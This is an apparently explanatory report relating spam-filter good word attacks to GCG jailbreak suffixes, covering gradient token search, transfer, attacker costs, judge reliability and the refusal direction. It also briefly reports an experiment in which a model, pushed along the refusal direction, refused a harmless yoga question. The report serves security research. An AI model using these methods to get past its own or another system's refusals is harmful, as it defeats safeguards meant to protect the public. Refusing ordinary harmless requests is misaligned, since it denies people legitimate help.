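# What early adversarial classification predicted about transferable jailbreak suffixes

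## Spam filters, aligned language models and the attacks on them

Adversarial classification studies classifiers whose inputs someone changes to make them err. The field developed around email. Between 2004 and about 2012, researchers worked out how spammers get past spam filters. They closely studied the good word attack, in which a spammer pads a message with words typical of legitimate email. Since 2023, a similar-looking attack has worked on aligned language models, which their developers have trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The attacker appends a string of text, called a jailbreak suffix, to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. A computer search finds the string, which usually looks like gibberish, and some of these strings also work on models that weren't used in the search. The question is how much about these suffixes a reader could have predicted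 from the spam research.

### How a spam filter learns

A statistical spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) turned each message into a list of yes/no features, most of them recording whether a particular word occurred, and kept the 500 that best separated spam from legitimate mail. It used a naive Bayes filter, which estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and treats the words as independent of one another within each category. This "naive" assumption is plainly false of English, but it reduces the calculation to addition.

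Suppose a word occurs in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. Its weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of those two rates, about +2.3. A word that occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about −1.6. (The absence of a word is evidence too, but the correction is small here.) The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, adds a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Any classifier that adds up one weight per word and compares the total with a threshold is a linear filter.

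The other linear filter in the early experiments, the maximum entropy filter, has the same form but learns its weights differently. It adjusts them all together to make the labels on the training messages as probable as possible, rather than counting each word separately. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail volunteers, using just under 290,000 features.

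### Why a lost message costs more than a missed spam

A spam filter makes a false positive when it blocks a legitimate message and a false negative when it lets spam through. Lowering the blocking threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Operators consider blocking a legitimate message worse than missing spam. A missed spam wastes a second or two of its reader's time, while a blocked message may be a job offer that nobody ever sees. Sahami and colleagues therefore blocked a message only when the filter put the probability of junk above 99.9%. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) explained that this threshold is right if losing one legitimate message is as bad as letting 999 spam messages pass. One version of the filter it evaluated caught 74% of the spam, and 99.4% of what it blocked was spam. By that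 standard, it was still worse than no filter, because the few legitimate messages it lost outweighed all the spam it caught. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer, and set the penalty for a false positive at 10, 100 or 1,000 times that for a false negative.

This caution helps the attacker because a high threshold leaves blocked spam closer to it, so a spammer needs less padding to get past the filter. Lowd and Meek mostly set their filters to a false positive rate of 10%. That sounds excessive, but they attributed part of it to users mislabeling their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became more vulnerable to good words.

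Developers of language models face a similar problem. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that refused every request would be perfectly safe but useless. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, and a developer who wants few of them has to accept some risk that the model will comply with harmful requests.

### What a language model does with a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

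Developers make a model refuse by further training, which shifts its probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request. This training does not add a filter, though a public chatbot may also have separate filters before or after the model. The model receives the request as part of a single token sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how chat software builds this sequence by joining the developer's instructions, the user's words and any retrieved documents. Special marker tokens show where one part stops and the next begins, but the architecture does not otherwise keep the parts separate.

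Appending a suffix means adding tokens at the end of the user's part of that sequence, leaving the request unchanged. The model computes every token of its reply from both the request and the suffix, so a well-chosen suffix can make a different reply likely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for 20-token suffixes that made the model likely to open with an agreement such as "Sure, here is". They reasoned that a model that has started to agree will probably carry on. Their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), swaps one token at a time, guided by gradients.

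The main difference between the two cases is what the attacker needs from the system. A filter sorts messages into two classes, and a spammer needs only the label "legitimate", whereas someone attacking a language model needs a useful open-ended answer. The padding in a spam message has to fool only the filter, since the human recipient can skip over it. The model that processes a jailbreak suffix must also write the answer, so the suffix can get past the refusal and still spoil the answer. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this when they joined three suffixes into one. Success on GPT-3.5 rose from 47.4% to 79.6%, but on GPT-4 it fell from 29.1% to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

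### What the attacker can see

How hard an attack is depends on what the target reveals. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

- **Weights and gradients.** The attacker holds the model and can calculate how any change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this.
- **Output scores.** The attacker can send inputs and gets back probabilities along with the result, which shows whether a change helped even when the result stays the same.
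- **Final output only.** The attacker sees the text of the reply or, with a spam filter, a yes/no decision.

The early spam papers are at opposite ends of this scale. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer who knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and gave their attacker only yes/no answers to test messages. An attack that sends such messages is an active attack, and the query budget is the number of messages the attacker can send.

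A passive attack uses no feedback from the target. The attacker works on a surrogate, a model or dataset that stands in for the target, and hopes that the result carries over. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or request it was not optimized for. Lowd and Meek's passive spammer used news articles, old Usenet postings and a public spam archive as the surrogate. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open-weight models, with full access to their gradients, and then tried them on commercial chatbots that returned only text. An attack can therefore involve different levels of access to the surrogate and the target.

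*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) qualifies the claim that attacks can succeed without any substantial knowledge of the target, because even an attacker with no access always knows what the target is for and can guess from that roughly what kind of data it was trained on. Knowing the defense is a separate advantage. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it.

### Attack success rate

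Researchers report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wants. This definition leaves open how many tries count as one attempt and who decides whether the behavior occurred.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through a problem with the common convention of counting a request as a success if any of several replies passes. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries will succeed at least once about 60% of the time, even though the attack has not improved.

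The second choice is worse, because a person or a program has to read the answers. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and they acknowledged that deciding this could require human judgment. People are slow, so most studies use an automated judge. The crudest type searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. Others are classifiers trained for the task, or general language models given grading instructions. Nguyen and colleagues used one judge of each type to score the same attacks on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage that each judge scored as successful, first for the plain request and then with a GCG suffix.

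| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0 → 34 | 30 → 90 | 8 → 74 |
| Trained classifier | 0 → 4 | 4 → 36 | 0 → 24 |
| Language model with grading instructions | 0 → 18 | 24 → 34 | 0 → 28 |

The suffix looks highly effective on Vicuna according to the first judge, but according to the third it raises the success rate by only ten percentage points over asking directly, a difference of five requests out of 50. Which judge is stricter also depends on the model. The classifier is far stricter than the language-model judge on Llama 2 but slightly more lenient on Vicuna.

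Checks against human readers suggest that no automated judge should be trusted much on its own. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with the readers' majority votes on 596 replies. A trained classifier caught 97% of the replies that people considered harmful but also flagged some harmless ones, while three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), with 6,642 human labels, found that judges were on average only slightly better than chance and that their mistakes inflated the measured success of many attacks. Its sample was hard because people labeled only replies that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges would presumably do better on a sample that included plain refusals.

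A judge may also make more errors on one model's responses than on another's, which distorts measurements of transfer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally vulnerable models score 60% and 46% for this reason alone. The same problem could affect any claim that a suffix works better on one model than on another.

Spam research had a milder form of this problem. Users disagreed about what spam was, so Lowd and Meek considered their raw error rates meaningless, but no one disputed whether a given message got past the filter.

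### From 2004 to 2026

Biggio and Roli date the field to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. Lowd and Meek followed with two papers in 2005. *Adversarial Learning* presents the theory of attacking a filter by sending it test messages, and *Good Word Attacks* reports the experiments with added words. Many later researchers thought the field began a decade after that, with image recognition. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a photograph could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and a large literature on such "adversarial examples" followed.

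Automated attacks took longer to succeed on text than on images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another, and several automated attacks on aligned models had failed before GCG worked in 2023. Zou and colleagues used small open models to find their suffixes. The suffixes broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as broken if any one of several suffixes succeeded.

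The studies of 2025 and 2026 are more systematic and in some ways less favorable to GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attackers and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, but it described current gradient-based attacks as unreliable and generally recommended other methods. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models to find out why only some transfer. Hofer and colleagues used GCG for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material a model reads for a user, and found that strings optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

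### What counts as a prediction

Lowd and Meek studied spam filters and were not forecasting chatbots. In this report, the spam work "predicted" something about suffixes if a result proved or measured on filters would imply it, assuming the result generalizes, and if an experiment could contradict it. "Attackers will adapt" does not count as a prediction because it fits any outcome.

A passive spammer could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. The figure of 150 has no meaning for a language model, but the more general claim that an attacker who has never interacted with the target can succeed with material gathered elsewhere still applies. That claim would be false for language models if suffixes never transferred. Lowd and Meek's theorems need more care because their main proofs assume a linear classifier, so they apply to a language model only to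 the extent that its decision to refuse behaves like a weighted sum.

The natural counterpart to the filter's verdict is whether the model complies, so a harmful request that the model answers corresponds to a spam message that the filter lets through. But a filter outputs its verdict directly, while someone has to judge from the model's response whether it complied. Inaccurate judgments can still be good enough to test whether suffixes transfer at all, but they may not be good enough to test predictions about which models the suffixes transfer to best.

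## How the early work modeled the attacker

The early papers describe an attacker who weighs the drawbacks of changing a message against the benefits. Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and a spammer, gave each player a payoff for every outcome, and worked out what a rational spammer would do.

### Costs and payoffs

In the experiments, the operator gains 1 for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses far more for each legitimate message the filter blocks. The operator may also have to pay for the information the filter uses, which costs almost nothing in email but can be a major expense in fields such as counter-terrorism.

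The spammer gets 20 if a spam message passes the filter and 0 if the filter blocks it, minus W(x, x′), the cost of changing the original message x into x′. W is the sum of the costs of the individual changes, such as each added word. It can also represent costs other than money spent, such as the sales lost when an advertisement is heavily altered.

The spammer's best strategy is to leave a message unchanged if it already passes the filter. Otherwise, the spammer finds the lowest-cost version that would pass and sends it if the cost is less than the gain from getting through, which is 20 here. If the cost is higher, the spammer leaves the message as it is and the filter blocks it.

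### Finding the cheapest change

A spammer who knows a naive Bayes filter's weights can calculate the effect of any change in advance. Call the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold its gap. Suppose that change i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs wᵢ, and let dᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The spammer's problem is then to

minimize w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

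subject to g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ ≥ gap.

A further constraint allows at most one replacement per word. The resulting problem is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone picks items to reach a total value with the least total weight. No known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently, so Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps. Their algorithm considers one word at a time and finds the replacements that lower the score by each number of steps with the least total weight. It can get as close to the exact answer as the spammer wants.

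In an invented example, a message to a linguistics mailing list has a gap of 4.0, and each added character counts 0.1 against the spammer.

| Word | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| linguistics | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| grammar | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| syntax | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| verb | 1.1 | 0.4 |

If the spammer chooses words by how much they lower the score per character, they add "syntax" and then "grammar", which lowers the score by 5.5, more than necessary, at a cost of 1.3. "Linguistics" alone lowers it enough and costs 1.1. The only cheaper pair, "syntax" and "verb", costs 1.0 but lowers the score by only 3.8, which is not enough. The spammer therefore adds "linguistics", since 1.1 is well below 20. If every word cost the same, the spammer could add the words with the largest effects first.

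No word in the table lowers the score by more than 4.5 per unit of cost, so a spammer with 20 to spend can't lower it by more than 90, even with an unlimited supply of words as good as "syntax". The spammer should therefore give up on any message with a gap larger than 90.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this strategy on a corpus containing 481 spam messages. With a false positive penalty of 10, the naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them before the spammer made any changes. When the spammer could add about 20 words per message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408. The synonym result is more worrying in one respect, because synonyms leave the sales pitch mostly intact and add no padding to notice.

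### What the game takes for granted

These results depend on a spammer who knows every weight in the filter, along with all the costs and payoffs on both sides. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, though they thought each player could often make a rough guess. They made several other assumptions:

- The spammer believes that the filter's operator is not expecting an attack.
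- The operator believes that the spammer plays the best strategy described above.
- Nobody has tampered with the messages used to train the filter.
- Changing a message directly never costs more than changing it by way of some intermediate version.

Because Dalvi's spammer believes the operator suspects nothing, he keeps optimizing against the ordinary naive Bayes filter even after the operator has replaced it with one built to anticipate this. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton identified this as a simplification in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010). The spammer has full knowledge of the original filter but doesn't know about the defense, so he is not an adaptive attacker. Dalvi and colleagues stopped there because finding a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon is generally intractable, since the number of possible strategies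 grows doubly exponentially with the number of features.

The 2023 suffix attack fits the assumptions well on the surrogates, because Zou and colleagues had full access to the models' weights and the models had no special defense against suffixes. It fits much less well on the commercial chatbots that were the eventual targets.

### Test messages in place of full knowledge

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek kept the cost but dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge. Their attacker begins with one spam message that the filter blocks, one legitimate message that it passes, and a cost function. The attacker can send test messages to see which get through, and tries, with a reasonable number of tests, to find a low-cost message that passes.

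They measured cost from an ideal message, which for a spammer is the version that would sell best. If aᵢ is the price of changing feature i, the cost of a message x is

a(x) = the sum over all features of aᵢ × |xᵢ − the value of feature i in the ideal message|.

When the features record only whether each word is present, the attacker's cost is the sum of the costs of all the words added or removed. Removing the product's name would presumably have a higher cost than removing most other words. If every change has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of words changed.

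The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes. In the invented example, where the spammer can only add words from the table, it is 1.1. It depends on the filter and the cost function but not on what the attacker knows, although a poorly informed attacker may fail to find the lowest-cost message. This makes it a sensible measure of a filter's strength, since when it is high, even the best-informed spammer has to spoil the message to get it past the filter.

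Lowd and Meek's attacker disguised messages with close to the minimum number of word changes. With a dictionary of 23,000 words and every change counted equally, the median disguise took 23 changes against the naive Bayes filter and 10 against the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek attributed the difference to the maximum entropy filter's larger number of heavy weights, which let a few words have more effect. The median disguise used 14% more changes than the minimum for naive Bayes and 17% more for maximum entropy, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker failed to start, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy.

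This version has no fixed payoff of 20, so the attacker never decides that a message isn't worth disguising. The cost function has to express everything the attacker cares about. Lowd and Meek noted that if every message has the same cost, the attacker needs no tests, because the legitimate message already passes and no other message has a lower cost. A spammer would then be sending an ordinary email instead of spam.

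### Classifying the attacks

By 2008 there were enough attacks in the literature to need sorting. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, used a taxonomy with three independent dimensions, developed with colleagues:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Influence | *Causative* attacks alter the training data; *exploratory* attacks leave training alone and exploit the finished classifier's mistakes |
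| Type of violation | *Integrity* attacks get harmful inputs accepted; *availability* attacks get legitimate inputs blocked or otherwise stop normal use |
| Specificity | *Targeted* attacks concern one particular input; *indiscriminate* attacks concern a broad class |

The two options on each dimension give eight classes of attack. For example, sending a filter's operator messages written to make the filter learn to block a competitor's offers is a targeted causative availability attack. Barreno classed Lowd and Meek's attacks as exploratory integrity attacks, and Dalvi's belong there too, because Dalvi assumed clean training data.

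A jailbreak suffix is also an exploratory integrity attack. It doesn't change the model's training, and it succeeds when the model treats a harmful request as acceptable. Its specificity depends more on the attacker's aim than on the string. Someone who optimizes a suffix for one request is making a targeted attack, while a researcher who looks for a single suffix that works on hundreds of requests is making an indiscriminate one. But a person who wants only one answer can use the researcher's suffix for a targeted attack.

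The classification puts good word attacks and suffixes in the same category, which is some reason to expect results to carry over. But it does not account for what the attacks require of the attacker, which differs considerably between the two.

### What a suffix costs the attacker

Like Dalvi's spammer when adding words, GCG leaves the original text unchanged. Dalvi's model gives the spammer a penalty, W, for each added word, but it is hard to see why 20 tokens of gibberish at the end of a request would carry a penalty for the attacker. No customer has to read them, and the attacker doesn't mind them. If W measures the harm done to the message, it is close to zero here.

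Dalvi's spammer tried to get past the filter with as few changes as possible. Zou and colleagues fixed the suffix's length in advance and maximized the chance of an agreeing reply, so they had no reason to look for a shorter suffix. Minimal adversarial cost can still be defined for a language model as the smallest number of added tokens that makes it comply, but that number is a poor measure of how hard the attack is.

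The rule that an attacker acts only when the cost is below the gain can still hold if the cost includes the computation needed to find a suffix, the queries needed to try it on the target, and the risk that the provider closes an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. Unlike W, most of the search cost does not recur with every message. A spammer whose disguised advertisement sells less loses something on each copy, whereas an attacker who finds a suffix that works on many requests needs to search only once.

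*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Random combinations of known techniques produced one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study gives only a lower bound on the cost for those models. It excluded GCG and other methods that keep adjusting an attack to a particular target. The prices still matter for suffixes, because a rational attacker who can get a working jailbreak for $58 won't spend more than that on optimizing a string.

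For attacks that sometimes fail, *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget per attempt by the attack success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and works 5% of the time, each success costs $40 on average. An attacker in Dalvi's game would attack if the answer were worth more than $40, provided every success delivered a usable answer.

### What takes the place of the legitimate message

Lowd and Meek's attacker started from a legitimate message that was known to pass. The obvious counterpart in a jailbreak is a harmless request, since the model will answer it and anyone can write one. The spammer needs such a starting point because he gets only yes/no answers. He works back from it towards the spam he wants to send, undoing changes as long as the message still passes. GCG doesn't use a harmless request because it can follow the surrogate's gradients and probabilities even while the model is still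 refusing.

GCG instead needs a description of success, which the agreeing opening ("Sure, here is…") provides. This opening helps the attacker less than a legitimate message helps the spammer, because the spammer knows from the outset that at least one message passes, while a GCG attacker has no guarantee that any suffix exists that will produce the desired opening.

Searching for a suffix that produces a chosen opening can also mislead the attacker, much as a cost function that treats all messages alike can. Zou and colleagues pointed out that if the target is only a first word such as "Sure", the search might find a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and agree to tell a joke instead. They therefore used a target that repeats the request, so that the model has to agree to that request. A match is then more likely to mean that the attack worked, but the target constrains only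 the first line of the answer.

### Whether compliance gives the attacker what he wants

Spam researchers knew that disguising a message could make it useless to the attacker. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues gave the example of a spammer who sends out a genuine call for papers for a journal, which would be hard to detect but would sell nothing. In their model, the attacker profits only from messages that get past the filter, and profits less from messages that are more heavily disguised. That suits language models better than Dalvi's fixed reward of 20, because a jailbreak may damage the model's answer without making the request any less clear to the person who wrote it.

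Measuring the damage is awkward, since few people can tell good instructions for a weapon from bad ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, either by instruction or by further training, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. For a model with safety training of its own, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote arithmetic problems to be about bombs and the like. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

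jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy.

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally solves 90% of problems but gets only 45% of its jailbroken answers right, the tax is 50%.

The tax varied widely between attacks. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it very little. How often an attack got past the refusal was a poor guide to the quality of the output. On grade-school mathematics, GCG and a rewriting attack called TAP succeeded about equally often, but TAP had one of the highest taxes and GCG's was far lower. This fits the early model if W measures the damage to the message, because TAP reworks the text around the question and GCG only adds text to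 the end.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found even less damage from suffixes. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using science questions, mostly from biology. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning effort. For GCG suffixes, it was close to zero on every model. Jailbreaks that added more tokens did more damage, which favors a short suffix, and unusual-looking text did no extra damage once they accounted for length. The effect of length may also help explain why joining three suffixes together backfired on GPT-4 in 2023.

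The questions behind these results were harmless, and the models would have answered them anyway. Zhu and colleagues did not require the jailbreaks to work, and most of the ones they collected could not get past the safeguards then in use. A ready-made GCG string that has no effect on a model's refusals might well have no effect on its answers to biology questions either. The results show that a suffix doesn't always distract a capable model, but not that a suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals would have as little effect on its answers.

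The two studies also differ on whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger ones did. The choice of attacks could explain the difference. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which a stronger model is better at decoding, but that skill doesn't help when a rewriting attack has already muddled the question. Even strong models may lose more on longer tasks. When Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out multistep biology research under nine of the jailbreaks, it lost 40% of its score on average, though they regarded this experiment as preliminary.

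The closest parallel to spam in this work is an attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which puts an optimized string in front of the request to fool a separate classifier that screens the conversation. Between 92% and 100% of the requests got past the classifier, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning effort lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Strings that were better at fooling the classifier did not reduce accuracy any further. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model ignores the string and answers the question, much as the recipient of a padded spam message skips to the advertisement. As the early work assumed, an attacker can apparently fool the filter with little effect on the reader when the two are separate.

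A low jailbreak tax doesn't make every compliant reply useful. The tax covers questions that have a definite answer, while most jailbreak benchmarks ask for procedures. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) checked the individual steps in replies that four benchmarks had labeled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled replies from three of the benchmarks, mostly because of factual or procedural errors, and none from the fourth. The samples had only 49 to 77 replies each, and the checking program also accepted 42% of a set of answers that models had deliberately made wrong. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) found a wider gap for attacks that write requests in an unfamiliar script, where only 116 of the 548 replies that addressed the harmful request contained specific harmful content.

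None of these replies came from a study specifically of suffixes, so the percentages can't be applied to suffixes directly. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, since GCG also looked much less successful on Vicuna when a language model graded the answers than when the judge only searched for refusal phrases. In the example with a cost of $40 per success, if only half the successes were usable, each usable one would cost $80. More generally, the cost per usable success is the cost of an attempt divided by the attack success rate, then divided by the share of successes that are usable.

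Barreno mostly treated attacks as zero-sum, with the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss. This is a reasonable approximation for spam that sells something, but it fails when a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent and gets the chemistry wrong. The attacker gains nothing, yet Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse requests on some subjects however poor its answer would be. A developer is right to count every such answer as a failure, but the resulting attack success rate will overstate what attackers get.

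## How added words sway a filter and how a suffix sways a model

Good words get spam past a linear filter because the filter does nothing but add. A naive Bayes filter scores a message by the logarithm of the odds that it is spam, which Lowd and Meek write as a sum:

log odds = log [P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)] + log [P(x₁ | spam) ÷ P(x₁ | legitimate)] + … + log [P(xₙ | spam) ÷ P(xₙ | legitimate)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the message's features. The first term is a constant that reflects how common spam is, and each other term is the weight of one feature. Adding a word with a negative weight lowers the total by the same amount whatever else the message contains.

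Suppose a spam message has six words with a weight of +2.3 each and the filter blocks any total above 4. Leaving out the constant, the message scores 13.8. Adding seven words with a weight of −1.6 each lowers the score to 2.6, so the message passes even though the six spammy words still count in full. A message with twelve spammy words would need 15 good words. The only limit is the supply of different good words, because repeating a word doesn't change the score in a filter that records only whether the word occurs. The maximum entropy filter has the same weakness.

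### The weights Lowd and Meek measured

Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages sent to different users the following week. The filters used nearly 290,000 features, which covered every word or other token that occurred at least ten times in training, along with details from the message headers.

The two filters' raw weights are on different scales. To compare them, Lowd and Meek kept the false positive rate at 10% and rescaled each filter so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers that message's score by 1% of the amount needed to get it through, and adding a list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

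| Rescaled weight | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative | −0.133 | −0.635 |
| Average negative | −0.024 | −0.023 |
| Average positive | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Most positive | 0.130 | 0.540 |

The average good word is about equally useful against either filter, and a little over 40 of them would get the median message through. The weights of a thousand would total about −23, enough for a message 23 times as far above the threshold as the median one. The filters differ in how much the strongest words help. Getting the median message past naive Bayes takes at least eight of them, while two words with weights close to the maximum entropy filter's most negative would get it past that filter.

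On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Its extreme weights made it easier to attack, but only for spammers who could find the most heavily weighted words. Spammers who had to guess did somewhat better against naive Bayes overall. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter resists attack.

### How GCG chooses tokens

A language model has no list of word weights to look up. GCG instead measures how close the model is to agreeing. Zou and colleagues define the loss, the quantity that the search tries to reduce, as

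loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request and suffix).

The loss is about 6.9 if the model assigns the opening a probability of one in a thousand, and about 0.7 if the probability is one in two. The search starts from a suffix of placeholder tokens.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there are hundreds of thousands of possible swaps, too many to run through the model at every step. GCG uses gradients to narrow them down. It represents the token at each position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, containing a 1 for the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list gives a number g for every token in the vocabulary, and replacing token a with token b changes the loss by roughly

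g(b) − g(a).

GCG uses these estimates to shortlist swaps for every position. It then runs the model on a random sample of these swaps, calculates the exact loss for each, keeps the best one and repeats the process with new gradients.

At each step, GCG in effect treats the model as a linear filter, with the gradient entries as word weights. In a real linear filter, these weights are exact and fixed, so an attacker could calculate them once and add the best words. In a language model they are only approximate, and every swap changes the weights of all the other tokens, so GCG has to check its estimates and keep recalculating them.

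A comparison of GCG with an older method, AutoPrompt, suggests that the effect of each suffix token depends heavily on the others. Both methods use the same gradients and tested the same number of candidates per step, but AutoPrompt picks a single position before each step, while GCG considers swaps at every position. GCG made Llama 2 output an exact harmful string 57% of the time, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt. If each token had an independent effect, working through the positions one by one should eventually lead to the same suffix.

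### From spam filters to HotFlip

Zou and colleagues credit the gradient estimate to AutoPrompt and to an earlier method, HotFlip. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a neural network that read news stories character by character and sorted them by topic. Coauthor Daniel Lowd had written the good word papers with Meek twelve years earlier, and *HotFlip* traces its line of research back to attacks on linear spam classifiers.

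HotFlip needs one run of the network and one gradient calculation to estimate the best single-character change. On average, changing about 4% of the characters was enough to make the network pick the wrong topic. Following several promising sequences of changes at once worked better than choosing the best change at each step, which again suggests that the combined effect of the changes isn't just the sum of their separate effects.

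HotFlip did much worse when it had to replace whole words without changing the meaning. On a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues found successful replacements for only 2% of the sentences the classifier had gotten right. GCG has no such restriction because its tokens don't have to mean anything. In this respect it is closer to the spammer's padding than to HotFlip, even though it uses HotFlip's mathematics.

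### A direction in place of word weights

The refusal direction is probably the closest thing in a language model to a spam score. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the refusal direction, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They used activations from the template tokens, which mark the boundary between the user's text and the reply. They repeated the calculation for different layers and tokens and kept the difference that had the most effect on refusals.

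If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, and x is a list of activations, then the strength of the refusal signal in x is

r · x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_d x_d.

This is a weighted sum, like the score of a linear filter. Arditi and colleagues tested whether it controlled refusal by changing it. Subtracting the refusal component from the activations at every layer and token made 13 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, far less likely to refuse harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

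They also looked at what a jailbreak suffix does to this signal in a small Qwen model. With 128 harmful requests, the signal was strong when they added nothing and stayed strong when they added random tokens. An optimized suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. This was a single suffix on a single model, but *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* repeated the measurement with 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. It defines a suffix's push as

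push = r · (activations without the suffix) − r · (activations with the suffix).

For a spam filter, the push would be the total amount the added words' weights subtract from the message's spam score. The request's own signal corresponds to that score before any words are added. If refusal worked like a linear filter, a suffix would succeed when its push lowered the request's signal below some threshold.

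The results mostly fit what a linear filter would predict. On all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to succeed on requests they had not been optimized for. On three of the four, requests with a stronger signal were harder to jailbreak. Changes at right angles to the direction would make no difference in a linear filter, but they had a smaller, measurable effect on these models, helping the attack on two and hindering it on the other two.

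Rewarding GCG for a larger push raised its success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but the strongest settings reduced it to about 1%. The push therefore seems to contribute to success, but an attacker can't simply maximize it.

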